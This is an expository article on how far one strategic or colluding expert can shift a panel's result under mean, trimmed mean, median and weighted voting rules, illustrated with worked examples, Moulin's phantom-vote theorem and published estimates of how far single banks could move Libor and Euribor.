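# How far one strategic expert can shift a committee's decision under different voting and aggregation rules

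## What the panel decides, what the expert wants and how a shift is measured

Many organisations ask a panel of experts for separate judgments and combine them using an aggregation rule, a formula fixed before anyone reports. Grant agencies average their reviewers' marks. Figure-skating organisers drop the highest and lowest scores and average the rest. To set Libor, the London interest rate long used worldwide as a benchmark for loans and derivatives, a calculation agent took a daily estimate from each bank on a panel, discarded roughly the top and bottom quarter and averaged the remainder.

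Anyone who knows the panel's rule can work out how a given report will change the result. A strategic expert chooses a report for that effect, whereas an honest expert reports what they believe. How far one strategic expert can move a panel is a question in social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's judgments or preferences into one. Concern about individual influence on a combined judgment goes back at least to the statistician Francis Galton, who in 1907 published the guesses that some 800 visitors to an English fair had made of the weight of an ox. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) reports that the median guess, the one in the middle of the ordered list, missed the true weight by only 0.75%. Galton distrusted the average because it "assigns voting power to cranks in proportion to their crankiness", a complaint quoted in *Trimming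 extreme opinions in preference aggregation* (Louis, Núñez and Xefteris, 2019).

### The model

A panel has *n* experts. Each holds a private belief about the right value and submits one report on a fixed scale, such as 0 to 100 or yes/no. A published aggregation rule combines the *n* reports into one result. The value might be a probability, an exam grade or next year's GDP. The experts need not be people. Dietrich and List mention animal groups choosing a nest site and AI agents whose outputs need to be combined. Five rules cover most cases.

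- Mean: add up the reports and divide by *n*.
- Weighted mean: multiply each report by that expert's weight, where the weights sum to 1, and add the products.
- Trimmed mean: drop a set number of the highest reports and the same number of the lowest, then average the rest.
- Median: put the reports in order and take the middle one.
- Weighted majority: each expert votes yes or no, and yes wins if the yes votes carry more than half of the total weight.

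Trimming no reports gives the mean, and trimming all but the middle report gives the median. The mean depends on the scale, so an average of earthquake severities changes with whether the experts use a linear or a logarithmic one. The median needs only an order from low to high, so it works even for grades of A, B and C. With an even number of experts, the median also needs a convention, such as taking the lower of the two middle reports.

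Unequal weights often reflect expertise. Martini and Sprenger (2015), in *Opinion Aggregation and Individual Expertise*, argue that a group that puts accuracy first may have good reason to defer to its better judges, whereas democratic procedures, such as elections and referenda, often require equal weights. Weights can also depend on money. French firms pay a training tax and choose which schools receive it. Renault and Trannoy (2011), in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation*, note that the resulting split is a mean of the firms' choices, with each firm weighted by the tax it pays.

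### What the expert wants

What a strategic expert reports depends on the rule and on the expert's preferred result, which is the one they would choose if the decision were theirs alone.

Some experts want the panel's result to equal their own estimate because they care about getting the answer right and trust their own judgment. They can still have a reason to misreport. If the panel averages its members' figures and an expert thinks the others' are too low, reporting a number above their own estimate pulls the average towards that estimate.

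Other experts want the result as high or as low as possible, whatever the truth. *Are Interest Rate Fixings Fixed?* (Eisl, Jankowitsch and Subrahmanyam, 2012) describes such motives among Libor banks, which might want to make their trading positions more profitable or to look more creditworthy than they were. Deutsche Bank calculated in September 2008 that a move of one basis point (0.01 percentage points) could make or lose it 68 million euros.

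A milder case is an expert who wants the result to equal their own estimate plus a fixed bias, such as a few extra points for work from their own field. This expert's preferred result still rises and falls with the evidence, unlike that of an expert who always wants the maximum.

Finally, where an agency funds every proposal above a pass mark, an expert may care only whether the result is above or below it. In *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (2007), Dietrich and List describe similar "outcome-oriented" members of a tenure committee, who care whether the candidate gets tenure but not what the committee concludes about the candidate's teaching and research.

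Most theorems about scores assume single-peaked preferences, which means that one result is best and results get worse with distance on either side of it. Office workers who have to agree on a temperature are a standard example. An expert who wants the maximum fits this assumption, with a peak at the end of the scale, and so do experts with the own-estimate and biased aims. The pass-mark aim fits only if satisfaction may stay level, rather than fall, as results move away from the peak. *Level-strategyproof Belief Aggregation Mechanisms* (2021) allows this, but Louis and colleagues do not. An expert who would accept a full budget or none, but considers a half-funded project the worst result, has two peaks, so these theorems do not cover that expert.

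In this example, five experts score a proposal from 0 to 100. Four report 30, 50, 70 and 75, and the fifth believes the right score is 60. If the fifth expert reports honestly, the mean is 57 and the median is 60. The table shows the fifth expert's best report under each aim, the result, and, in brackets, the change from the honest result.

| What the fifth expert wants | Best report under the mean | Mean | Best report under the median | Median |
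|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own estimate, 60 | 75 | 60 (+3) | 60 | 60 (0) |
| As high as possible | 100 | 65 (+8) | 100 | 70 (+10) |
| Own estimate plus 4 | 95 | 64 (+7) | 64 | 64 (+4) |
| At least 62 | 85 or more | 62 to 65 (+5 to +8) | 62 or more | 62 to 70 (+2 to +10) |

### What "strategyproof" means

A rule is strategyproof if no expert can gain by reporting anything other than their preferred result, whatever the others report. The median has this property when preferences are single-peaked, and Hervé Moulin described the whole family of such rules in 1980. An expert whose preferred result lies above the median can't raise the median by reporting a higher number, and reporting a lower one can only leave it unchanged or move it further away. The mean lacks this property. In the first row of the table, the expert who wants 60 gets it by reporting 75.

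"Strategyproof" concerns the report of a *preferred result*, though people who choose rules often take it to mean that experts will tell the truth. *The Limits of Tolerance* (2025), which applies the idea to panels that set standards, states that the guarantee covers what a member reports as preferred. In the second row of the table, the fifth expert's belief is 60, but the expert wants the maximum and can safely report 100 under the median. The panel never learns of the belief, and the result moves by 10 points, which is more than the same expert achieves under the mean.

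So a strategyproof rule yields honest beliefs only from experts who want the result to equal their own estimate. In a 2007 article, Dietrich and List give the example of an oil company owner on a panel that must judge whether carbon dioxide emissions warm the planet. A yes will raise the owner's taxes, so the owner may well believe the answer is yes but want the panel to say no. Dietrich and List complain that the literature is often unclear about the difference between believing something and wanting the group to accept it. They also separate opportunities to manipulate, which depend only on the rule, from incentives, which also depend on motives. Whether panel members want their own beliefs to prevail is therefore an empirical question, to be settled by examining their interests rather than the rule.

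The same caution applies to Dietrich and List's remark, in the later paper, that each of Galton's fairgoers had the best chance of bringing the median into line with their own estimate by giving that estimate. This is true of a fairgoer who wanted the median to match their estimate. A farmer selling the ox and paid by the pound according to the median guess would have wanted a high median, and so would have had a reason to overstate the weight.

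A shared interest in the truth does not guarantee honesty either. Louis and colleagues recall David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks's 1996 argument that even when all jurors want the correct verdict, it is rarely rational for each to vote for the verdict they believe correct. A juror's vote matters only when it is pivotal, meaning that it decides the result given the others' votes, and such an even split among the others is itself evidence about the case. A juror who wants the correct verdict may therefore vote against their own first opinion.

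### Four measures of influence

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that nearly every voting rule for three or more options can be manipulated, so knowing this about a particular rule tells us little. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) notes that the theorem doesn't show how difficult the manipulation is. It also doesn't show how large the effect would be. That has to be measured, and the right measure depends on which effect matters.

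Reach is the range of results that one expert can produce when the others' reports stay fixed. In the panel above, the fifth expert's reach runs from 45 to 65 under the mean and from 50 to 70 under the median. Computing reach requires no knowledge of what the expert believes or wants, so it is the measure to use when nobody has reliable information about motives. Under the median, reach depends heavily on the other experts' reports. If the middle two of those reports had been 59 and 61 instead of 50 and 70, the fifth expert's reach would have shrunk to two points. In a yes/no vote, an expert's reach includes both answers exactly when the expert is pivotal.

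Shift is the result after a strategic report minus the result after an honest one. The bracketed figures in the table are shifts. To compute a shift, an analyst needs a view about what the expert believes and wants, so it is the right measure for a known conflict of interest, such as when a panel needs to know how many points a reviewer's stake in the applicant added. Renault and Trannoy make the same comparison for whole electorates. They call the gap between the average that strategic voters produce and the average of their true tastes the strategic bias. An expert can have a wide reach and a shift of zero if the honest result already suits them.

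Loss of accuracy measures how much worse the panel did, which neither of these figures shows. It is the extra distance between the result and the true value that the strategic report causes. If the proposal really merits 58, the expert who pushes the mean from 57 to 65 raises the error from 1 to 7, a loss of 6. If it merits 66, the same push cuts the error from 9 to 1. Judging a rule fairly therefore requires averaging the loss over many cases. For a choice between two options, *The Calculus of Committee Composition* defines accuracy as the probability that the panel picks the better one, and the loss is the fall in that probability. Some decisions, such as how heads of government divide a common budget, have no true value, so loss of accuracy is undefined, though shift can still be measured.

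The breakdown number is the smallest number of colluding experts who can push the result as far as they like within the scale. It is the measure to use when the concern is bribery, a cartel or stolen accounts. For the median of five scores it is three, because any three experts who report the same score set the median. If a few of Galton's fairgoers had guessed zero or a million pounds, the median would have barely moved.

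The breakdown number can be misleading for the mean. On a scale without ends, a single expert can move the mean anywhere. On a scale from 0 to 100, each of five experts controls at most 20 points, so the mean reaches 100 only if all five report 100. By the breakdown number, the mean then looks very robust, even though each expert can still move it on every occasion. Reach, unlike the breakdown number, measures this individual influence.

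When experts rank candidates instead of scoring them, a shift has no natural unit because there is no set number of points between one winner and another. In *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?*, Berker, Conitzer and colleagues (2026) propose counting how many extra copies of a voter's honest ballot the election would need before honesty served that voter at least as well as the best lie. This count requires no assumption about how strongly the voter prefers one candidate to another.

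### What the other experts do in the meantime

Every figure in the table is calculated with the other four reports held fixed. This is the simplest assumption, and under the weighted mean it gives a formula for the expert's best report. Write *w* for the expert's weight, *S* for the weighted sum of everyone else's reports and *p* for the preferred result. The panel's result is *S* + *w* × report, so the best report is (*p* − *S*) / *w*, or the nearer end of the scale if that number falls outside it. For the fifth expert with a preferred result of 60, *w* is 0.2 and *S* is 45, so the best report is (60 − 45) / 0.2, which is the 75 in the table. Renault and Trannoy build their analysis on this calculation. Holding the other reports fixed suits an audit after the event, when all the reports are on file. Eisl and colleagues did this with real Libor submissions, changing those of one, two or three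 banks and recomputing the rate.

Before the event, the other experts may be strategic too. Suppose the colleague who reported 30 wants the panel's result to be 30. Seeing the mean at 60, that colleague drops to 0, the mean falls to 54, and the fifth expert has a reason to report 100. These adjustments stop at a Nash equilibrium, a set of reports in which no expert could get a better result by changing only their own report. This is the natural standpoint for a published rule that the same interested people use repeatedly, since they have had time to adjust to one another. It also requires more of the analyst, who must have a view of everybody's aims.

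The two standpoints can lead to very different conclusions. Berker and colleagues consider voters who may either lie or cast a fixed number of extra honest votes. For a single voter facing a fixed electorate, honesty is the better choice under many common rules if the number of extra votes is large enough. When all voters choose at once, the extra votes enlarge the electorate, and under some rules no number of them makes it an equilibrium for everyone to vote honestly, even with three voters.

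The last standpoint is the worst case, in which the designer ignores motive and assumes an adversarial expert who reports whatever harms the result most. If the proposal merits 58, the adversary on the panel above reports 0 rather than 100, because a mean of 45 is further from 58 than a mean of 65 is. Even if no such expert exists, the assumption gives a limit that holds for every possible aim, since no expert can leave the result more than 13 points from the truth, given the other four reports. But a rule chosen to guard against an imaginary adversary may be too pessimistic and waste good information from honest members.

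"Worst case" has a second meaning in the literature, based on the expert's point of view. In *Worst-case Strategy-proofness* (2026), the voter is a pessimist who assumes that the others' votes will be as bad as possible for an honest ballot. A rule passes the test if honesty is still the voter's best choice under that assumption. This requirement is weaker than full strategyproofness, and it does not limit the damage a hostile expert can do.

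## Combining scores by average, trimmed average or median

One expert's reach under any of these rules is the result when the expert gives the highest possible report minus the result when the expert gives the lowest. To calculate it, we number the other experts' *n* − 1 reports from lowest to highest, as *y*[1] to *y*[*n* − 1].

### One expert's reach

Under the mean, each extra point on an expert's report adds *w* points to the result, where *w* is the expert's weight, so the expert can shift the result by up to *w* times the length of the scale. With *n* equally weighted experts, *w* is 1/*n*. On a scale from 0 to 100, one of five experts can therefore shift the result by up to 20 points, and one of fifty by up to 2. The other reports determine where this range of possible results lies on the scale, but not its width. The same applies to probabilities if the panel simply averages them.

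An expert can shift a trimmed mean even when the panel drops their report, because that report affects which other score is dropped. Suppose the other four experts report 42, 48, 55 and 61, and the panel drops the highest and lowest of the five scores. If the fifth expert reports 0, the panel drops the 0 and the 61 and averages 42, 48 and 55. If the fifth expert reports 100, the panel drops the 100 and the 42 and averages 48, 55 and 61. Changing the report from 0 to 100 therefore replaces 42 with 61 in the average and raises the result by 19/3, or about 6.3 points.

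In general, let the panel drop *t* reports at each end, with *t* at least 1, and average the *n* − 2*t* that remain. A very low report from the expert fills one of the *t* places at the bottom, which keeps *y*[*t*] in the average. A very high report fills a place at the top instead, so *y*[*t*] drops out and *y*[*n* − *t*] comes in. The rest of the average stays the same. Hence:

reach under a trimmed mean = (*y*[*n* − *t*] − *y*[*t*]) / (*n* − 2*t*)

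If the expert's score falls between *y*[*t*] and *y*[*n* − *t*], the panel keeps it, and each extra point on it adds 1/(*n* − 2*t*) points to the result. In the panel of five, that is a third of a point, compared with a fifth under the mean. Trimming therefore narrows the range in which changing the score affects the result, but increases the effect of each point within that range.

When only one report remains after trimming, as with the median of an odd-sized panel, the divisor *n* − 2*t* is 1, and the reach is the gap between the others' two middle reports. The median equals the expert's report whenever that report falls inside the gap. With an even number of experts, the reach depends on how the panel defines the median. If the panel takes the lower of its two middle reports, the reach is *y*[*n*/2] − *y*[*n*/2 − 1]. If it averages the two, the reach is half the distance from *y*[*n*/2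 − 1] to *y*[*n*/2 + 1].

The others' *n* − 1 reports divide the scale into *n* gaps, counting the ones at either end. Under the mean, the expert's reach is the average length of all *n* gaps. Under a trimmed mean, it is the average length of the gaps left after dropping *t* gaps from each end. Under the median of an odd-sized panel, it is the length of the middle gap.

### Two panels of five

In the panel above, the gaps are 42, 6, 7, 6 and 39. In a split panel, where two of the other experts report 10 and two report 90, the gaps are 10, 0, 80, 0 and 10. The fifth expert believes the right score is 50 in both cases.

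| Others' reports | Rule | Honest result | Lowest possible | Highest possible | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42, 48, 55, 61 | Mean | 51.2 | 41.2 | 61.2 | 20 |
| 42, 48, 55, 61 | Trimmed mean, one dropped at each end | 51 | 48.3 | 54.7 | 6.3 |
| 42, 48, 55, 61 | Median | 50 | 48 | 55 | 7 |
| 10, 10, 90, 90 | Mean | 50 | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| 10, 10, 90, 90 | Trimmed mean, one dropped at each end | 50 | 36.7 | 63.3 | 26.7 |
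| 10, 10, 90, 90 | Median | 50 | 10 | 90 | 80 |

When the other four experts roughly agree, the trimmed mean and the median both cut the strategic expert's reach to about a third of what it is under the mean. The trimmed mean limits it slightly more than the median here only because the gap between the middle two of the other four reports is a little wider than the gaps on either side. If those four reports were evenly spaced, the two rules would give the same reach.

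On the split panel, the fifth expert can shift the result further under the median than under the average or trimmed average. The panel will adopt any score the expert names from 10 to 90. This is consistent with Dietrich and List's point that the median is robust to outliers, since a report of 100 has no more effect here than one of 90. But the median gives no protection against a report between 10 and 90, where no other expert has scored.

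Adding experts doesn't necessarily reduce one expert's influence on the median. *Robust Sparse Voting* (2022) proves that for any limit *L* on one voter's influence, there is a very large electorate in which a single malicious voter can move the median by 2*L*. For instance, if 500 people report 10 and 500 report 90, one more voter can move the median by 80 points but the mean by only a tenth of a point.

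A single expert on a panel of five can therefore shift the result by at most 20 points under the mean, 33.3 under the trimmed mean and 100 under the median. The median limits the expert more than the mean does when the two middle scores of the other four experts are less than 20 points apart. The trimmed mean limits the expert more than the mean does when the highest and lowest of those four scores are less than 60 points apart. An organisation with records of past panels can check how often each condition held.

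Such records may not show which expert, if any, was strategic. In that case, it is useful to calculate the furthest that any one member could have moved the actual result. Privacy researchers call this quantity local sensitivity and use it to measure how much a published statistic depends on one person. *Accuracy Gains from Privacy Amplification Through Sampling for Differential Privacy* (2021) gives the formulas. For the median of an odd number of reports, it is the larger of the two gaps on either side of the middle report. For the mean, it is the distance from the lowest report to the top of the scale or from the highest report to the bottom, whichever is larger, divided by *n*. With reports of 42, 48, 50, 55 and 61, no single member could have moved the median by more than 5 points or the mean by more than 12.2.

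### Unequal weights

With a weighted mean, the reach is still *w* times the length of the scale. To find a weighted median, the panel sorts the reports, adds up their weights from the lowest report upwards and stops at the first report where the running total reaches half of the total weight. If the running total is exactly half, any number from that report to the next one is a median. *Robust Sparse Voting* takes the number closest to zero, which on a scale from 0 to 100 is the lower end of that range.

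If an expert with weight *w* reports 0, *w* is added to the running total first, so the others' weights need to supply only ½ − *w* before the count stops. If the expert reports 100, *w* is added last, so the others' weights must supply the full ½. The expert's reach is the distance between the scores at which the count stops in these two cases.

Suppose the fifth expert has a weight of 0.4 and the experts who report 42, 48, 55 and 61 have 0.15 each. The weighted median is the score at which the total weight, added up from the lowest score, passes 0.5. If the fifth expert reports 0, the total reaches 0.55 at 42, so the result is 42. If the fifth expert reports 100, the total doesn't pass 0.5 until 61, so the result is 61. The expert can therefore move the result by 19 points, compared with 7 at a weight of 0.2. Under a weighted mean, an expert with a weight of 0.4 could move it by 40 points.

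The comparison reverses once the expert has more than half the weight. The others' combined weight is then below half, so the weighted median is always the expert's own report, and the expert can set it anywhere on the scale. With a weight of 0.55, the expert can move the result across 100 points under the weighted median and 55 under the weighted mean. An expert with exactly half the weight can set any result between the others' lowest and highest reports, and the tie rule determines whether the expert can push the result outside that range. If the panel breaks ties by taking the lower value, the expert can bring the result down to 0 but can't raise it above the others' highest report.

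A panel can also use a cutoff other than the median's 50%. In 1954, the Iranian Oil Consortium adopted such a rule for setting Iran's annual oil output. Each member company voted for an output level, with its vote weighted by its fixed share of output. The consortium then chose the highest level at which companies with at least 70% of the shares had voted for that level or more. Under this rule, any company with more than 30% could hold output down to its own figure, but a company needed at least 70% to push it up alone.

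### What the expert gains by misreporting

The next table shows the least exaggerated report that achieves the fifth expert's aim, with the shift in brackets. The expert's honest belief is 50, and everyone has equal weight again.

| Others' reports and the expert's aim | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42, 48, 55, 61; wants 50 | 44 (−1.2) | 47 (−1) | 50 (0) |
| 42, 48, 55, 61; wants as high as possible | 100 (+10) | 61 (+3.7) | 55 (+5) |
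| 10, 10, 90, 90; wants 50 | 50 (0) | 50 (0) | 50 (0) |
| 10, 10, 90, 90; wants as high as possible | 100 (+10) | 90 (+13.3) | 90 (+40) |

The median removes the reason to misreport only for the expert who wants a score of 50. An expert who wants a high score gains by misreporting under all three rules, and on the split panel gains most under the median.

The rules also differ in how large a lie the expert has to tell. To get the full effect under the mean, the expert has to report 100, which anyone looking at the scores would notice. Under the median, 55 is enough, and a check for outliers would miss it because the other members' scores range from 42 to 61. The trimmed mean falls in between, since the expert only needs to report 61, matching the highest of the other scores. All of this assumes that the other members don't change their scores. Louis and colleagues show that when everyone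 on the panel is strategic, nearly all of them report one end of the scale or the other under any trimming short of the median.

### Moulin's theorem and phantom votes

The zeros in the median column follow from how the rule works. Call the others' two middle reports *a* and *b*, with *a* the lower. The result is the expert's report if it lies between them, *a* if the report is below *a*, and *b* if it is above *b*. The result is therefore always the number from *a* to *b* closest to the expert's report, so an expert who reports the preferred result gets the best one available. If the expert prefers 70 and *b* is 55, the result is 55 whether the expert reports 70 or 100.

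The mean isn't strategyproof, and neither is the trimmed mean, because it too averages any report it keeps.

Moulin's 1980 theorem covers rules that ask each expert for one number, the preferred result, and treat all experts alike. Such a rule is strategyproof for all single-peaked preferences exactly when it is the median of the *n* real reports and *n* + 1 phantom votes, which are artificial reports that the designer fixes in advance. Some of these rules are wasteful. If all *n* + 1 phantoms are set at 50, for example, the result is 50 whatever the experts want. If the panel must also never choose a result when another would suit some expert better and no expert worse, only the medians with *n* − 1 phantoms remain.

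With five experts, there are four phantoms. Placing two at 0 and two at 100 leaves the ordinary median. Placing all four at 0 makes the result the lowest real report, so a proposal gets a high score only if every expert gives it one. Three at 0 and one at 100 select the second-lowest report. Four at 50 keep the result at 50 unless all five experts are on the same side of it, when the result is the report nearest to 50. A designer can thus build caution or a default into the rule without giving any expert a reason to misstate a preferred result.

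Phantom votes can also fix the median's weakness on split panels. With four phantoms at 20, 40, 60 and 80, the fifth expert's reach is the gap between the middle two of eight numbers: the four colleagues' scores and the four phantoms. On the split panel, these are 10, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80, 90 and 90, so the reach is 20 points instead of 80. On the first panel, the middle two are still 48 and 55, so the reach remains 7. Because the phantoms are 20 points apart, an expert's reach can never exceed 20 points, which is the reach under the mean.

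The drawback is that the phantoms pull some results towards the middle. If four experts report 90 and one reports 10, the ordinary median is 90 and the mean is 74, but the median with evenly spaced phantoms is 80. If all five experts report 90, the result is still 90.

*Solidago* (2022), which describes a system for combining many contributors' scores, uses a smoother version of the same repair, the quadratically regularised median. The ordinary median is the number with the smallest total distance from the reports. The regularised version adds to that total a penalty that grows with the square of the distance from a default value, so a lone vote can move the result only until the penalty outweighs it. If the penalty is *L*/2 times the squared distance, adding a contributor with weight *w* moves the result by at most *w*/*L*. With a default of 50, an *L* of 0.1 and a weight of 1 for each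 expert, the fifth member of the split panel can move the result from 50 only as far as 40 or 60. On the first panel, the reach is still 7.

*Solidago* also measures how polarised the contributors are, using their distances from the regularised median. The measure is high if most contributors disagree with that median. A panel that uses an ordinary median could run a similar check and ask for more discussion or more reviewers when few scores are near the median.

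### How many colluders each rule withstands

The breakdown number extends the analysis from one expert to a group. Its value depends heavily on whether the scale has ends.

| Rule | Breakdown number on a scale without ends | On a scale from 0 to 100 | Both numbers for five experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | *n* | 1 and 5 |
| Trimmed mean, *t* dropped at each end | *t* + 1 | *n* − *t* | 2 and 4 |
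| Median, odd *n* | (*n* + 1)/2 | (*n* + 1)/2 | 3 and 3 |

If a trimmed mean drops the *t* highest and *t* lowest of *n* scores, *t* + 1 colluders can move the result as far as they like on a scale without ends, because at least one of their extreme scores survives the trimming. On a scale from 0 to 100, if the honest members all report 0, it takes *n* − *t* colluders to move the result to 100, because they must fill every place in the average as well as the *t* places dropped at the top. The median is therefore the hardest of the three rules to break on a scale without ends and the easiest on a scale from 0 to 100. The median with evenly spaced phantoms behaves like the mean on a bounded scale, reaching 100 only if all five experts report 100.

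When an even-sized panel takes the lower of its two middle reports, colluders can lower the result more easily than they can raise it. On a panel of six, three members can bring the result to 0, but it takes four to bring it to 100. Under a weighted median, any group with more than half of the total weight can set the result, however small the group is.

Published breakdown points need some care because statisticians define the term in different ways. *Breakdown and Groups* gives a definition, credited to Donoho and Huber in 1983, based on the smallest share of altered reports that can move an estimate without limit, which is three-fifths for the median of five reports. The online statistics text *Robust estimators* uses the largest share that can't, which is two-fifths for the same median. Both definitions are for estimates on an unbounded scale. *Upper and Lower Bounds for Breakdown Points*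 starts from a more general definition that also fits a bounded scale, where breakdown means that altered reports can bring the estimate arbitrarily close to an end of the scale. A textbook statement that the mean has a breakdown point of zero is therefore correct for a sum of money but misleading for marks out of 100.

Colluders who fall short of the breakdown number may still be able to push the median as far as the most extreme honest report, but not beyond it. If three honest experts report 42, 48 and 55 and two colluders report 100, the median is 55.

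### How far one bank could move Libor and Euribor

Eisl and colleagues measured these effects on real submissions. They collected the banks' daily submissions for three benchmark rates on three-month loans, covering 1,895 days from January 2005 to June 2012. The benchmarks were Australian dollar Libor, US dollar Libor and Euribor, the euro benchmark. By the end of the period, their panels had 7, 18 and 43 banks, respectively. Euribor's agent dropped about 15% of the submissions at each end, a smaller share than Libor's agent dropped.

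For each day, the researchers raised the lowest submission to equal the highest and recalculated the rate. They used the difference from the published rate to measure how far one bank could move it. They repeated this with the lowest two and the lowest three submissions, and again with other rules in place of the trimmed mean.

On 29 June 2012, the seven banks on the Australian dollar panel submitted 3.90, 3.99, 4.00, 4.00, 4.01, 4.02 and 4.03%. The agent dropped the lowest and highest submissions and averaged the rest, giving a rate of 4.004%. Had the bank at 3.90 submitted 4.03 instead, the agent would have dropped the 3.99 and one of the two 4.03s, and the rate would have been 4.012%. The reach formula gives the same increase, (4.03 − 3.99)/5 = 0.008 percentage points, or 0.8 basis points. The median would have risen by one basis point, from 4.00 to 4.01%.

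Over the whole period, the rate was hardest for a single bank to move under the median. The table shows the average shift in basis points. The random draw sets the rate to a randomly chosen submission from those left after trimming.

| Rule | Australian dollar Libor, one bank | Three banks | US dollar Libor, one bank | Three banks | Euribor, one bank | Three banks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.46 | 3.28 | 0.74 | 1.88 | 0.37 | 0.97 |
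| Trimmed mean | 1.13 | 3.47 | 0.45 | 1.50 | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| Median | 0.98 | 3.82 | 0.27 | 1.14 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| Random draw | 1.11 | 3.48 | 0.49 | 1.46 | 0.18 | 0.54 |

These shifts are small for interest rates, but the contracts that depended on them were very large. Based on Deutsche Bank's own 2008 estimate of the value of a basis point, a shift of 0.45 basis points would have made or lost the bank about 30 million euros.

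Replacing the trimmed mean with the median would have cut one bank's average effect by about half for Euribor, 40% for US dollar Libor and 13% for Australian dollar Libor. With three colluding banks on the seven-bank Australian panel, the order of the rules reversed, and the median became the easiest to move. Three banks are one short of the breakdown number, but if the lowest three raise their submissions to match the highest, four of the seven are the same and the median rises to the top of the honest range. Eisl and colleagues conclude that no choice of rule can protect a panel that small against collusion, and that it needs more members.

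Drawing one submission at random from those left after trimming was meant to make the rate harder for a manipulator to predict. It left the average shift almost unchanged, because the random draw equals the trimmed mean on average. But it made the outcome more variable. For one bank on the Australian panel, the standard deviation of the shift rose from 1.28 to 1.98 basis points.

A bank could shift Libor much further when the banks' submissions were far apart. Around the collapse of Lehman Brothers in September 2008, the highest and lowest submissions differed by more than 100 basis points. For three banks on the US dollar panel, the average shift under the trimmed mean was 0.16 basis points before July 2007 and 2.15 afterwards. The rule and the trimming stayed the same, but the gaps between submissions widened. The benchmark was easiest to move during the crisis, when banks also had the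 most reason to hide their difficulties.

These figures describe what a bank could have done, and they depend on which bank is chosen. The bank with the lowest submission has the most room to raise the rate. On the June day above, the bank at 4.01 would have raised the rate by only 0.4 basis points if it had submitted 4.03. The study also treats the recorded submissions as honest, although US regulators penalised Barclays for attempted manipulation dating from as early as 2005.

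For groups, however, some of the figures are too low, because the simulated banks never go above the highest submission on file. This limit makes no difference to a single bank under a trimmed mean. But the Australian panel had eight members for most of the period, and its agent dropped the two highest and two lowest submissions. Three colluding banks could therefore have kept one extreme submission in the average and moved the rate as far as they were willing to.

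The submissions alone would probably not have exposed the manipulation, because banks changed rank constantly. A typical member of the Australian panel moved up or down by about 13.5% of the panel's length from one day to the next. Investigators relied instead on emails and phone calls. Eisl and colleagues cite one statistical clue, from a 2010 paper by Snider and Youle. A bank that has something to lose from false reporting has no reason to go past the point where the agent starts dropping submissions. Manipulated reports should therefore bunch near that cut-off, and Snider and Youle found evidence that they did.

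The figures come from a January 2013 draft. The published version, *The Manipulation Potential of Libor and Euribor* (2017), also finds that other ways of setting the rate could significantly reduce the effect of manipulation. Much of Euribor's advantage came from the size of its panel. Its submissions were more spread out than Libor's, with an average range of 15.9 basis points against about 12, but with 43 banks, the gaps between neighbouring submissions were small. Enlarging Libor's panel would not necessarily have worked as well, because each bank reported what it would pay to borrow, and new members with different credit ratings might have widened the spread of submissions. Euribor banks instead estimated the rate between hypothetical prime banks, which any number of banks could do.

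## Combining votes with equal or unequal weights

In a yes/no vote, one expert can either change the decision or leave it as it is. An expert's influence over many decisions therefore depends on how often that expert is pivotal.

### The chance that one vote is pivotal

Suppose five experts vote by simple majority on questions that have a right answer. Each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The fifth expert is pivotal when the other four split two against two. There are six ways to choose which two of the four are right, and the probability that a given pair is right and the other two are wrong is 0.7² × 0.3² = 0.0441. The fifth expert is therefore pivotal with probability 6 × 0.0441 = 0.2646.

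In all other cases, at least three of the four agree, and the fifth vote makes no difference. They agree on the right answer with probability (4 × 0.7³ × 0.3) + 0.7⁴ = 0.6517. Hence:

panel's accuracy = 0.6517 + 0.2646 × (probability that the fifth expert votes correctly)

If the fifth expert is honest, they vote correctly with probability 0.7 and the panel is right 83.7% of the time. If they always vote wrongly, the panel's accuracy falls to 65.2%. The loss of 18.5 points equals the probability that the expert's vote is pivotal (0.2646) multiplied by the expert's honest accuracy (0.7). The same formula gives the loss under a weighted majority, as long as the votes are independent.

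An expert can vote wrongly every time only by knowing the right answer every time. Most strategic experts know less or have a different goal, and they do less damage.

| What the fifth expert does | Votes correctly | Panel's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Votes honestly | 70% | 83.7% |
| Always votes yes, when yes is right half the time | 50% | 78.4% |
| Always votes against their own opinion | 30% | 73.1% |
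| Always votes wrongly | 0% | 65.2% |

The effect of an expert who always votes yes differs greatly between cases, which the average does not show. On a grant panel, this expert raises the share of good proposals accepted from 83.7% to 91.6%, but cuts the share of bad proposals rejected to 65.2%.

In a panel of *n* experts, where *n* is odd and each expert is right with probability *p*, one expert is pivotal with probability C(*n* − 1, *m*) × (*p*(1 − *p*))^*m*. Here *m* = (*n* − 1)/2 is half the number of other experts, and C(*n* − 1, *m*) is the number of ways to choose *m* of those others. The table applies this formula to larger panels. Its last column shows how often one expert would be pivotal if the others were guessing.

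| Experts | Pivotal, others right 70% of the time | Accuracy, all honest | Accuracy, one always wrong | Pivotal, others guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26.5% | 83.7% | 65.2% | 37.5% |
| 11 | 10.3% | 92.2% | 85.0% | 24.6% |
| 21 | 3.1% | 97.4% | 95.2% | 17.6% |

Adding competent, independent experts quickly reduces one expert's influence, because the others rarely split evenly. On questions so hard that the others are guessing, the chance that one expert's vote decides the outcome falls much more slowly, roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the panel's size. A strategic expert therefore has the most influence on the hardest questions.

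### Weight is not power

Three members of a committee have weights of 3, 2 and 2, and a proposal needs a majority of the 7 votes. A majority requires at least two members, and any two are enough. Each member therefore decides the outcome exactly when the other two disagree, so the member with three votes has no more power than the others. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi give a starker example in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (2004). With weights of 12, 9, 6 and 2, the first three members have equal power and the fourth has none, because its two votes can never turn a losing side into a winning one.

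The Banzhaf index measures a member's power as the share of the other members' possible yes/no combinations in which that member is pivotal. In the committee of three, the other two can vote in four ways and disagree in two of them, so each member's index is ½. The index treats all combinations as equally likely, as if the others voted by tossing fair coins.

According to *Voting Power Measurement* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2004), in 1946 the geneticist Lionel Penrose proposed essentially the same measure as the Banzhaf index, which the lawyer John Banzhaf reinvented in the 1960s. Penrose started from how often a member ends up on the winning side. If every member votes by tossing a fair coin, the probability of this is one half plus half the member's Banzhaf index.

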